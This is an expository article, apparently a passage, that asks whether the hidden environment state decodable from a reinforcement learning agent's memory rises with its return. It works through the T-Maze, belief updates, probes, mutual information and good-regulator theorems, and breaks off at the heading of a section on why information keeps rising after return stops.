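# Does the hidden state decodable from a reinforcement learning agent track its competence?

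## What does it mean to decode hidden state from an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then changes and gives the agent a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's parameters to increase the reward its actions produce. The usual measure of competence is the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with each reward weighted slightly less for every step before it arrives.

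An agent's observation often leaves out something that matters. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces this problem using the example of a robot that has to find its way around an office building, where different places can look alike and the robot's movements and sensors are unreliable. Such an environment is partially observable, and the part of its true state that the agent does not observe directly is the hidden environment state.

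An agent with memory can make up for some of this, because past observations carry information about what the present one leaves out. If it does, its activations, the numbers its network computes at each step, should contain traces of the hidden environment state. A researcher can look for these traces by training a second model, called a probe, to predict the hidden state from the activations. The state's decodability is how well the probe predicts it. It is an open question whether decodability rises with return and, if it does, whether good control is the reason.

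### The T-Maze

Bakker's T-Maze, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), is a small task that isolates the memory problem and serves well as a running example. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it sees a cue indicating which way to turn at the far end to reach the treasure. Every step of the corridor after that looks the same. The agent can recognise the junction when it gets there, but nothing about the junction indicates which way to turn.

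*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) uses a version with a corridor of length 50, where the treasure lies either up or down. The correct turn gives a reward of 4, the wrong turn or bumping into a wall gives −0.1, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.98, so a reward that arrives after 50 steps is multiplied by 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36.

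A perfect agent therefore earns about 1.46 per episode. An agent that walks straight to the junction and then guesses earns 4 half the time and −0.1 the other half, which comes to about 0.71 after discounting. So an agent can earn nearly half of the best possible return without memory, but to earn the rest it must remember one bit it received fifty steps earlier.

### Histories and beliefs

The best action can depend on the agent's whole history, meaning all its observations and actions so far. This history is awkward to work with because it grows with every step. The classical remedy is to replace it with a belief, which is the probability distribution over environment states given the history.

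Bayes' rule gives the update. Suppose the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. Its new belief in a state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another and $O$ the probability of an observation in a given state. The sum pushes the old belief forward through the action. The factor in front favours states that fit the new observation, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one.

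Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate belief updating with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal. The agent can recognize the goal but can't tell the other squares apart. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and a move into either end wall leaves it in place. The agent starts with belief 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. Before accounting for that observation, the probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The observation rules out the third square, and rescaling the others gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the agent has probably been moving into the east wall.

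In the T-Maze the update is much simpler. The state combines one of 51 positions with one of two layouts, giving 102 non-terminal states. Once the agent has seen the cue, the belief puts all its weight on the true state, as long as the agent's moves are reliable. Lambrechts and colleagues also ran a version where 30% of moves go in a random direction, which leaves the agent uncertain about its position.

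An optimal policy can always be a function of the belief alone. An action's expected reward is an average over states, weighted by the belief. The probabilities of the next observation depend only on the belief and the action, and the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and that observation. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same expected future reward under every plan, so the same action is best in both. Statisticians call a summary of the history with this property a sufficient statistic.

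Sufficient information is not always necessary, though. At the T-Maze junction, the agent needs to know the layout but not how many steps it has taken. An agent that estimates the value of its position also has some reason to track its distance to the treasure, because the treasure is worth more the nearer it is.

### Memory in a recurrent network

Exact beliefs are rarely available because the update needs the true $T$ and $O$, which the agent usually lacks, and the sum over states becomes unmanageable in large environments. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), deep reinforcement learning instead compresses the history into a learned vector because exact beliefs take too much computation.

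A recurrent network does this one step at a time. It carries a vector $h_t$, the memory state, and computes the next one from the previous one, the last action and the new observation:

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Most papers call $h_t$ the "hidden state", which is confusing because it is different from the hidden state of the environment. The belief update takes the same inputs in the same order, with $b$ in place of $h$. That parallel led Lambrechts and colleagues to ask whether a network trained on reward ends up approximating the belief update. The training objective doesn't include beliefs, so answering this question requires measurement.

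### Training and scoring a probe

The researcher freezes the agent's weights and lets it play new episodes. At every step she records the activations and the true value of some hidden variable, which the simulator can supply. She then trains the probe to predict the variable from the activations. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible value and picks the value with the largest sum. Because it has little capacity, a good score suggests that the information was already easily accessible in the activations.

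Training the decoder must not change the agent. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) trained a separate classifier on a network's representation and blocked the classifier's training signal from flowing back into the network. The network had learned, without reward, to predict the observations of an agent that moved at random in a walled room and could see only a small square around itself. The classifier output a distribution over positions and orientations, which behaved much as a belief should. It stayed broad until the top wall came into view at step 32, shrank at once to three neighbouring states, and settled on one about 20 steps later. *Echo of Bayes* (2025) reports a similar result for trained recurrent networks in two environments, where probes reconstructed belief distributions close to the true ones.

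A probe has to be scored on episodes it was not trained on. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses 70% of episodes for training and 30% for testing, keeping each episode whole. Splitting by single steps would inflate the probe's score. Steps 20 and 22 of a T-Maze episode, for example, share a layout and very likely have similar memory states, so a probe trained on both has practically been trained on the answer for step 21.

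Even then, raw accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose a probe for the T-Maze layout scores 0.80. Each layout comes up half the time, so always naming the same one scores 0.50. The probe gap, accuracy minus this majority-class baseline, is 0.30. Allchin also reports recovery, the share of the possible gain that the probe achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60.$$

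If one layout came up three times in four, the same accuracy of 0.80 would mean a gap of 0.05 and a recovery of only 0.20.

Comparing probe gaps alone across tasks can mislead. In Allchin's parity task, a string of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. At each step, the agent has a one-half chance of choosing the symbol, which is otherwise random. The reward is 1 if the final number of 1s is even. The hidden state is whether the count so far is odd or even. A network trained directly to report that state reaches a probe gap of about 0.46, and one trained the same way on a similar task with three hidden states reaches about 0.60. A gap of 0.30 is therefore about two-thirds of the directly trained network's gap on the parity task, but half on the three-state task.

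Return is also easy to misread. Allchin normalises it by dividing the agent's success rate by the best achievable one. In the parity task, a perfect player wins whenever it controls the last symbol and half the time otherwise, so the best achievable rate is 0.75. Random play wins half the time, which gives it a normalised return of 0.67.

The histories used in these measurements usually come from the agent under study (on-policy data), so they change as the agent learns. An untrained agent in the T-Maze may spend most of an episode near the start, where its position is easy to guess. Allchin therefore also runs a probe on histories from random play. A high score on any histories shows only that the information is present, and the agent may never use it.

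### Mutual information

Lambrechts and colleagues used a different measure. Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable carries about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two are independent, and it picks up any kind of dependence, including kinds a linear probe would miss. But the probabilities in this formula are unknown for a 32-number memory state, so they have to be estimated indirectly.

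The method, the mutual information neural estimator, trains a network $F$ to distinguish two sets of pairs. In the matched pairs, a memory state comes with the belief from the same step. In the shuffled pairs, it comes with a belief drawn from elsewhere in the data. For any $F$ whatsoever,

$$I(h;b) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[F] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{F}\right],$$

in natural units, which become bits on division by $\ln 2$. Training pushes the right-hand side up, towards the true value. If memory and belief have nothing to do with each other, no $F$ can tell the sets apart and the bound stays at zero.

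The result is an estimate of a lower bound, so a low value can mean that the memory state holds little information or that $F$ failed to find it. The estimate can be checked in the T-Maze, where a perfect agent spends equal time in each of the 102 states and the belief therefore contains $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits. The estimates for the best agents were about 6.5 bits, so the bound was nearly tight there. This kind of check is difficult in environments with continuous states.

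Of those 6.67 bits, the layout accounts for one and the position for the other 5.67. An agent that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the cue would score 5.67 bits and still have to guess at the junction, while an agent whose memory state held only the cue and the current observation would score about 1.3 bits and turn correctly every time. The total is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent has the one bit that decides the turn, and a probe aimed at the layout alone tests for that bit more directly.

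### Three ways to compare agents

Interest in such measurements comes partly from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control systems. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their theorem covers only regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible. A broader, graded version would say that the better an agent controls its environment, the more of a model of it the agent must contain. That version predicts a correlation between return and decodability, which researchers can look for by comparing checkpoints, network sizes or seeds.

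Checkpoints are copies of one agent's parameters saved during training. They are easy to collect, and plotting return against decodability across them gives a curve for each run. But almost everything about an agent changes between its first and last checkpoints, including the histories it produces. Any quantity that grows with training will correlate with return across checkpoints, whether or not return depends on it.

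Comparing networks of different sizes varies capacity while holding the task and training method fixed. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, for example, reports that a recurrent network trained to estimate value encodes belief information only when its capacity is sufficient. Even if decodability and return are correlated over training, they may not be correlated across network sizes. A large network has room for information that its actions don't use, so decodability could keep rising with size after return has reached its maximum. A small network could store little besides the T-Maze cue and still reach the maximum return of 1.46.

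Another option is to compare runs that differ only in their seed, the random number that makes one training run unfold differently from another with identical settings. These runs have the same training length and size, so neither can produce the correlation. But this comparison requires some runs to fail. Bakker trained ten runs at each corridor length, and with his main method all ten succeeded at every length up to 50. That left hardly any difference in success between runs for decodability to correlate with, even if the two might have moved together closely within each run. Some runs did fail in longer corridors, and only there could anyone have tested whether the failed runs had lost the cue.

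Mixing the comparisons can make a relationship look stronger than it is within any one group. Lambrechts and colleagues also tested agents on a mountain walk in which the agent receives only a noisy altitude reading and no information about which way it faces. Across all five types of recurrent network, the rank correlation between return and mutual information was 0.62. Within single types, it was 0.69 for one but below 0.45 for the other four, with a low of 0.23. Differences between network types probably account for some of the pooled correlation, and even the correlations for single types mix checkpoints with seeds.

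## Does theory predict that a better agent must encode more?

If good control requires a model, return and decodability should rise together under any training method. Several theorems connect control with models, but their definitions of a model differ, and some cover only perfect agents. The T-Maze is simple enough that we can work out directly how much an agent with a given return must remember.

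### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby consider a system in some state $s$ and a regulator that takes an action $r$, where the state and action together determine an outcome $z$. A good regulator keeps the outcome steady. They measure the outcome's variability by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify it, and call a regulator optimal if no other achieves a lower entropy.

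All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must have the same outcome. If two of them had different outcomes, shifting probability towards the action with the more common outcome would make the outcomes less evenly spread. That always lowers the entropy, which an optimal regulator has already minimised. With only two outcomes, for example, a change from 60/40 to 70/30 lowers it from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. A simpler regulator could therefore take just one of these actions in each state and do equally well. It would follow a rule that assigns one action to each state, $r = h(s)$, which is what Conant and Ashby meant by a model. They acknowledged that some optimal regulators follow no such rule, and described those as unnecessarily complex.

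A rule of this kind can be nearly trivial. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) uses the standard example, in which the regulator is a thermostat and the system's state is the randomly fluctuating outside temperature. If the house were perfectly insulated, the best thermostat might leave the heating off whatever the weather. It would still count as a model of the weather, because "always off" is a constant function of the outside temperature.

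Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in general form in *General agents contain world models*. They read the theorem as establishing only that the policy is deterministic, a condition met even by a policy that takes the same action in every state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, extends the objection to a related result in control theory, arguing that both results define an internal model so loosely that the definition fits systems that don't use one.

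Wentworth (2021) adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof assumes that the regulator can see the system's state directly. In the T-Maze, an agent that could see the layout at the junction would not need memory.

The theorem's proof also assumes that the regulator cannot be improved, so the theorem implies nothing about a regulator that falls slightly short. The claim that a better regulator must encode more needs its own proof.

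### When an optimal memory must match the belief

Wentworth also offers a repaired theorem that bears much more directly on what an agent's memory holds. In its setup, information arrives in two parts. The regulator sees the first part and keeps some summary of it, $M$. The second part determines which decision problem, or "game", the regulator faces, and the regulator must choose its action using only $M$ and the second part.

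Suppose that the regulator maximises expected utility, that $M$ holds as little information as optimal play allows, and that for any two different beliefs about the system, at least one game has a different best action under each. Then $M$ must match the belief exactly. If two first parts led to different beliefs but left the same summary, the regulator would play some game badly. If they led to the same belief but left different summaries, $M$ would hold more information than it needs.

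The condition on the games matters a great deal. For example, a T-Maze might have an unreliable cue that is right nine times in ten when it is bright and seven times in ten when it is faint. An agent that only has to turn can forget how bright the cue was, because it should follow the cue either way. But if the junction sometimes offers a sure reward of 3 for not turning, the agent has to remember the brightness. With a reward of 4 for a correct turn and −0.1 for a wrong one, turning is worth 3.59 on average after a bright cue and 2.77 after a faint one, so the agent should refuse the offer after a bright cue and accept it after a faint one.

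This theorem also applies only to optimal regulators with minimal memories, not to those that come close. Ordinary training on reward does not enforce minimal memory. A network with spare memory can encode the belief along with any amount of useless detail, or much less than the belief if its task doesn't require the rest.

### A model recovered from the agent's choices

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does relate how competent an agent is to how accurate a world model it must encode. They consider environments with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions and some route from every state to every other. The agent sees the full state. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$.

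A goal in this theorem is a set of desired states or actions with a time limit, which can be "now", "at the next step" or "eventually". Goals can follow one another in a sequence, whose depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals it contains. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest sequence.

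The failure rate $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 72% of the time, and the same proportion must hold for every goal up to depth $n$. From the choices of any such agent it is possible to compute estimates $\hat P$ that satisfy

$$\left|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(1-P(s' \mid s,a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

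for $n > 1$.

For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/(50 \times 0.9)} \approx 0.105$ for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 51, and at most $\sqrt{0.5/(500 \times 0.5)} \approx 0.045$ for an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 at depth 501. The second agent fails much more often, but its choices guarantee a more accurate model because it can pursue much longer goals. For a transition with probability 0.01, the first agent's bound is 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent might treat this rare event as impossible.

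The extraction works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely action $a$ in state $s$ is to lead to $s'$. She gives the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways: take action A first and then make the transition at most $k$ times in ten attempts, or take action B first and then make it more than $k$ times in ten. The agent's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing.

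Suppose the true probability is 0.7. For $k = 6$, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35 and the chance of more is 0.65, so a perfect agent takes B. For $k = 7$, the chances are 0.62 and 0.38, so it takes A. The researcher raises $k$ from 0 to 10, sees the agent switch from B to A at $k = 7$, and estimates the probability as 7/10.

A less reliable agent, with $\delta = 0.5$, may pursue the worse alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives estimates of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must switch at 7.

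The method doesn't require looking inside the network, which Richens and colleagues count as an advantage because it works even if the weights are private. They also point out that the policy is a function of the activations, so the activations must encode the model too. But this gives little assurance that a researcher could find the model with a probe. The estimate above took eleven queries, each of which revealed only one comparison. The guarantee is about the agent's whole pattern of responses to different goals, while the activations at any one step need only support the choice made at that step.

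The theorem does not apply directly to the T-Maze for three further reasons. It concerns how the environment changes, whereas a probe for hidden state looks for a fact about the current episode. It also assumes that nothing is hidden, and it requires competence at many goals, while the T-Maze agent has only one. Richens and colleagues show that an agent whose goals extend only to the next step can be optimal without any model, because some optimal agents of this kind would make the same choices whatever the transition probabilities were. A perfect score on a narrow task therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent has a model.

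Their experiment suggests that the theorem's exact conditions matter less in practice. They trained agents on random experience of an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered deeper goals, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

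Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, provided that the failure rate $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent could choose its first action by tossing a coin and then pursue the resulting alternative as well as possible. It would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its first actions would reveal nothing about the probabilities. Below that limit, the guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. For a transition with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and depth 51, the bound on the error is about 0.19 instead of 0.105. The paper also extends the theorem to partially observable environments, but the evidence is still the agent's answers to queries rather than the contents of its memory.

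### Looser senses of having a model

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model but redefines what it means to have a model. An observer decides which joint states of the agent and environment are acceptable, such as those with a room temperature between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty region of acceptable joint states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

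Whenever this holds, the observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with what the agent senses. Each belief is a list of possible environment states, without probabilities. One way to construct these beliefs is to list, for each internal state, every environment state that can occur with it inside the region. The agent and environment never leave the region, so the true environment state is always on the list.

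A device with a single internal state can be a good regulator, and its "belief" then never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept such trivial models, which is how they account for simple robots that perform tasks with no apparent model. They also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. Under their definition, a system either is a good regulator or is not, and the theorem does not require a better regulator to have a more detailed model. A probe could find nothing in the activations of a good regulator without contradicting the theorem.

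Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, does offer a graded claim. He treats the world and the regulator as computer programs and measures the complexity of the world's output by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A good regulator makes this output $\Delta$ bits simpler than it would be without regulation. Ruffini gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. Given the observed output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is then at most a constant times $2^{M-\Delta}$, where $M$ is the information that the two programs share. This upper limit halves for each bit by which $M$ falls short of $\Delta$.

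Ruffini concludes that regulators which share little information with their worlds become exponentially unlikely as $\Delta$ grows. But the inequality applies to one regulator-world pair at a time, and there may be very many pairs with little shared information, so it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. The prior is also over all programs, which is very different from the distribution of networks that reward training produces. And $M$ describes the regulator's whole program, so even a high value doesn't show that any of the shared information is in its memory at a particular step.

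### What memory must keep apart

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about memory. The agent must act well in several versions of an environment, called domains, without being told which one it is in. If a good agent passes through the same observed state in two domains, and no action in that state is good in both, then the agent's memory must differ between the domains.

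How much it must differ depends on how good the agent is. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ be the most that the agent's return falls short of the best achievable in any domain, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ be the least it loses by taking a wrong action at the shared state. Let $\rho$ be a lower limit on the probability that a near-optimal agent is at that state at step $t$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Each wrong action there costs at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$, discounted by $\gamma^t$, so a small overall shortfall leaves room for few wrong actions. Their probability is at most

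$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}.$$

The agent's actions depend only on its memory and its goal. If it nearly always acts correctly in both domains, its memory states must differ between the domains about as reliably as its actions do. Yamin and colleagues measure the difference between the two distributions of memory states by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The distance is at least $1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2$, with one $\eta$ for each domain. This graded bound holds for any way of turning histories into memory states, including ones that look nothing like a belief update.

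Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent can see which arm it should reach, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. Nothing in the corridor shows whether they are swapped, so the agent has to try an arm and see which way it moves. They trained eight copies of each type of agent, then trained one decoder to predict the domain (whether the controls were swapped) from the agent's activations at the fork, and a second to predict the next state from the activations and the action.

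| Agent | Success rate | Domain probe accuracy after trying an arm | Next-state error at the fork (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Three-step window of observations and actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent, observations only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent, observations and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |

On the first visit to the fork, the probe was at chance for every agent, as it had to be. On later visits, it was almost perfect for every agent with memory. The theorem doesn't cover those later visits, so the probe results illustrate its argument but don't test the inequality. The theorem measures shortfall against an agent that suits the domain from the start and passes the fork once. An agent that has to guess on its first visit chooses wrongly at least half the time in one of the domains, and that alone makes its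 shortfall as large as the bound allows.

The other columns show that success and decodability can be only loosely related once an agent has some memory. The recurrent agent that saw only observations had the lowest success rate of the three and the largest reduction in next-state error, 63%. The agent with the three-step window had the highest success rate and the smallest reduction, about 30%. The three agents' ranking by success could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors on the success rates are around 0.1. But the table gives no sign that the more successful agents held more information about the environment's dynamics.

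Yamin and colleagues also prove that if an agent's memory allows accurate predictions of value for a rich enough set of additional goals, the local dynamics can be decoded from it. The decoder's error shrinks as those predictions improve. This result already assumes something about what the memory contains, so a high return on the original task isn't enough for it to apply.

### The floor in the T-Maze

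In the T-Maze, an agent's return sets a lower bound on how accurately the layout can be decoded from its memory state. Suppose that an agent walks straight to the junction and turns correctly with probability $p$. The junction looks the same in both layouts, so any dependence of the turn on the layout must come from the memory state. A decoder could compute the agent's turn from that state and name the layout in which the turn would be correct. It would be right with probability $p$, so the best decoder must be right with probability at least $p$.

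A linear probe is enough if the network has a linear output layer. Such a network scores each turn with a weighted sum of the memory state and takes the turn with the higher score. The difference between the two scores is also a weighted sum, and its sign gives the turn. A linear probe with the weights of this difference would therefore identify the layout with accuracy $p$. If there are more layers between the memory state and the scores, this argument applies only to the last of them.

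The same reasoning gives a minimum in bits. Before anyone looks at the turn, the layout is uncertain by one bit. Once the turn is known, the only remaining question is whether it was correct, and the uncertainty about that is at most the binary entropy

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The turn therefore carries at least $1 - h(p)$ bits about the layout. The memory state must carry at least as much, since the turn can't contain information about the layout that the memory state lacks. The return is $0.98^{50}\,(4p - 0.1(1-p))$.

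| Probability of a correct turn, $p$ | Return | Minimum bits about the cue, $1-h(p)$ | Minimum recovery for the best probe, $2p-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.08 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.31 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1 | 1 |

The argument behind Yamin and colleagues' bound gives the same result if the two layouts are treated as the two domains. A wrong turn reduces the reward by 4.1 before discounting, so an agent that turns correctly with probability $p$ in each layout has $\eta = 1 - p$. The total variation distance is then at least $2p - 1$. For two equally likely layouts, the best possible accuracy is one half plus half of this distance, so it is at least $p$, as before.

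The required probe accuracy therefore rises linearly with return, but the required number of bits rises slowly at first and then much faster. The first half of the improvement over guessing, from a return of 0.71 to 1.08, requires only 0.19 bits, and the second half requires the other 0.81. An agent that lingers in the corridor earns less for the same $p$, so these minimums still hold.

The relation doesn't extend below the return from guessing. An agent that always turned the wrong way would earn about −0.04, yet it would need the full bit to do so. The argument also relies on the corridor being featureless. If it were wide enough, the agent could walk along the left side for one cue and the right side for the other. Its position would then preserve the cue, so its memory state could be empty.

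An agent's return sets a lower bound on the decodability of whatever its action depends on, but no upper bound. A network can retain the cue perfectly until the junction while its output layer does not use it, in which case a probe scores 1.00 and the agent earns 0.71. The lower bound means that no agent can have high return and low cue decodability. Agents could have any other combination, and whether return and decodability rise together across agents depends on how training changes both.

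Theory doesn't even set a minimum on how much an agent must encode about variables that its action doesn't depend on. An agent can turn correctly without remembering its position, yet most of the roughly 6.5 bits in the best agents that Lambrechts and colleagues trained were about position. Something else, such as learning to estimate value, must have led the agents to encode it.

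## Does decodability rise with return as an agent trains?

Lambrechts and colleagues tracked decodability and return through training in five environments. In all five, the memory state carried more information about the belief as return rose. The relationship was uneven, though, and looks more like a rise followed by a plateau than a straight line.

### Training and measurement

The agents learned by deep recurrent Q-learning, in which a network reads the history so far and outputs one number for each action. This number, the Q-value, estimates the discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. After each move, training pushes the estimate towards the target

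$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\eta', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\eta'$ the history after the move.

In the T-Maze, the target for a correct turn is the treasure's reward of 4. Once the network has learned this value, the target for the last step of the corridor becomes 0.98 × 4 = 3.92. Values spread backwards in this way to the start, where walking on has a value of 1.46.

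During training, the agent took its highest-valued action four times in five and an exploratory action otherwise. In the T-Mazes, half of the exploratory actions were moves to the right, so the agent reached the junction more often than it would have by wandering. Lambrechts and colleagues added this bias because they regarded exploration as a separate problem from memory.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents on a similar but harder task in which the agent first has to find the cue. Three types of memory network did no better than guessing at the junction, with success rates of 0.49 to 0.50. When the same three types received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, every run reached at least 0.68. An agent that hardly ever sees the cue has little chance to learn to remember it,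 so the fairly smooth curves from the T-Maze may depend on the help with exploration.

Three of the five environments were T-Mazes. Two had corridors of 50 and 100 steps, and the third had a 50-step corridor where 30% of moves were in a random direction. The other two environments were versions of the mountain walk. The agent starts near one corner of a square map and tries to reach a summit near the opposite corner. Its reward at each step is its altitude relative to the summit, which is always negative, so the best route is quick and keeps to the ridges. The agent always faces north in the easier version, but in the harder one it faces one of four directions and has to work out which from its altitude readings.

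Positions on the mountain are continuous, so nobody can write down the exact belief. Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses about the agent's state, moves each guess according to the action taken, and then resamples the set in favour of guesses that fit the latest reading. They used this set in place of the exact belief when estimating mutual information.

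They compared five types of recurrent network: the standard LSTM and GRU, a simplified relative called the MGU, and the BRC and nBRC, which were designed to hold memories for a long time. They trained each type four times in each environment, for a total of 100 runs. At intervals during each run, they measured the agent's average return and the mutual information between its memory state and the belief, using histories from its current policy.

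### How closely the two measures moved together

The table gives two kinds of correlation between return and mutual information. Pearson's coefficient measures how well a straight line fits the points. Spearman's uses only the rank order of the values, so it is high whenever one quantity reliably increases with the other, even if the relationship is curved. The pooled figures combine all five network types, and the ranges run from the lowest correlation for a single type to the highest.

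| Environment | Pearson, pooled | Pearson, by type | Spearman, pooled | Spearman, by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| T-Maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.37 to 0.66 |
| Mountain, always facing north | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.59 |
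| Mountain, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.23 to 0.69 |

Every correlation coefficient is positive across all network types and environments. This is decent evidence that decodability and return tend to rise together in this setting, though training time alone could produce such correlations.

Lambrechts and colleagues report that, at a given episode in the 50-step T-Maze, the network types with higher returns also had more information about the belief. In the 100-step T-Maze, the MGU overtook the BRC in average return after about 2,000 episodes, and it also overtook the BRC in information. The LSTM trailed on both measures in all three mazes. Training time can't explain this agreement between return and information, because the agents being compared had trained for equally long. Architecture still could, since a network that is better at retaining any kind of information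 for fifty steps would probably do better on both measures.

### A rise followed by a plateau

A straight line describes these results poorly, which is almost unavoidable in the mazes without random moves. A trained agent that always takes its highest-valued action has no randomness of its own, so in these mazes only two episodes are possible, one for each layout. An agent that walks straight to the junction therefore averages a return of about 1.46 if it turns correctly in both layouts, 0.71 if it always turns the same way, or −0.04 if it is always wrong. Agents that waste steps or bump into walls can earn returns in between, but return mostly changes in jumps, while mutual information can change by small amounts.

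Comparing Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients also helps. Suppose a tenth of an agent's checkpoints date from before it learned the task and score far lower on both return and information than the rest. Suppose too that, within each group, small differences in return are unrelated to small differences in information. Pearson's coefficient will be close to 1, because a line through two distant clusters fits well. Spearman's will be only about 0.27, because it uses rank order, which is mostly noise here.

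In several results, the coefficients mostly reflect the difference between agents that have learned the task and agents that haven't. They are much weaker evidence about whether a slightly better agent encodes slightly more information. The nBRC in the 50-step T-Maze has the highest Pearson coefficient in the study, 0.93, but a Spearman coefficient of 0.40. On the easier mountain, the pooled Pearson and Spearman coefficients are 0.59 and 0.30, and Lambrechts and colleagues note that the best policies there, with returns around −20, form a separate group with more information on average.

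If return levels off while information goes on varying, rank correlations should be highest for the networks whose return takes longest to level off, and they mostly were. The LSTM struggled in the 50-step T-Maze and had the highest rank correlation there, 0.78. In the 100-step version, the GRU and LSTM both struggled and had the two highest, 0.71 and 0.60. In the mountain task with an unknown direction, the two types that did worst, the LSTM and BRC, again had the two highest. The T-Maze with random moves is an exception, since the LSTM struggled there too but had the lowest rank correlation of the five types, 0.37.

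There also seems to be a threshold of mutual information below which networks don't reach the highest returns. In the 50-step T-Maze, every network that reached the maximum return had at least 5 bits, and the minimum in the 100-step version was also about 5 bits. In the version with random moves, the best policies all had at least 4.5 bits. On the mountain with an unknown direction, return rose steeply as mutual information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

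An agent needs only about 1.3 bits to turn correctly in the T-Maze, so the 5-bit threshold reflects what these networks happened to learn together, not how much information the task requires. The layout can account for only one of the 5 bits, so at least 4 must concern the agent's position, which is enough to narrow it from 51 squares to the equivalent of about three.

Part of it may also come from which squares the agents visited. An agent that never leaves the first four squares visits only eight states, counting both layouts, so its belief contains at most 3 bits, and even a perfect memory can't score higher than that.

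### Why information keeps rising after return stops

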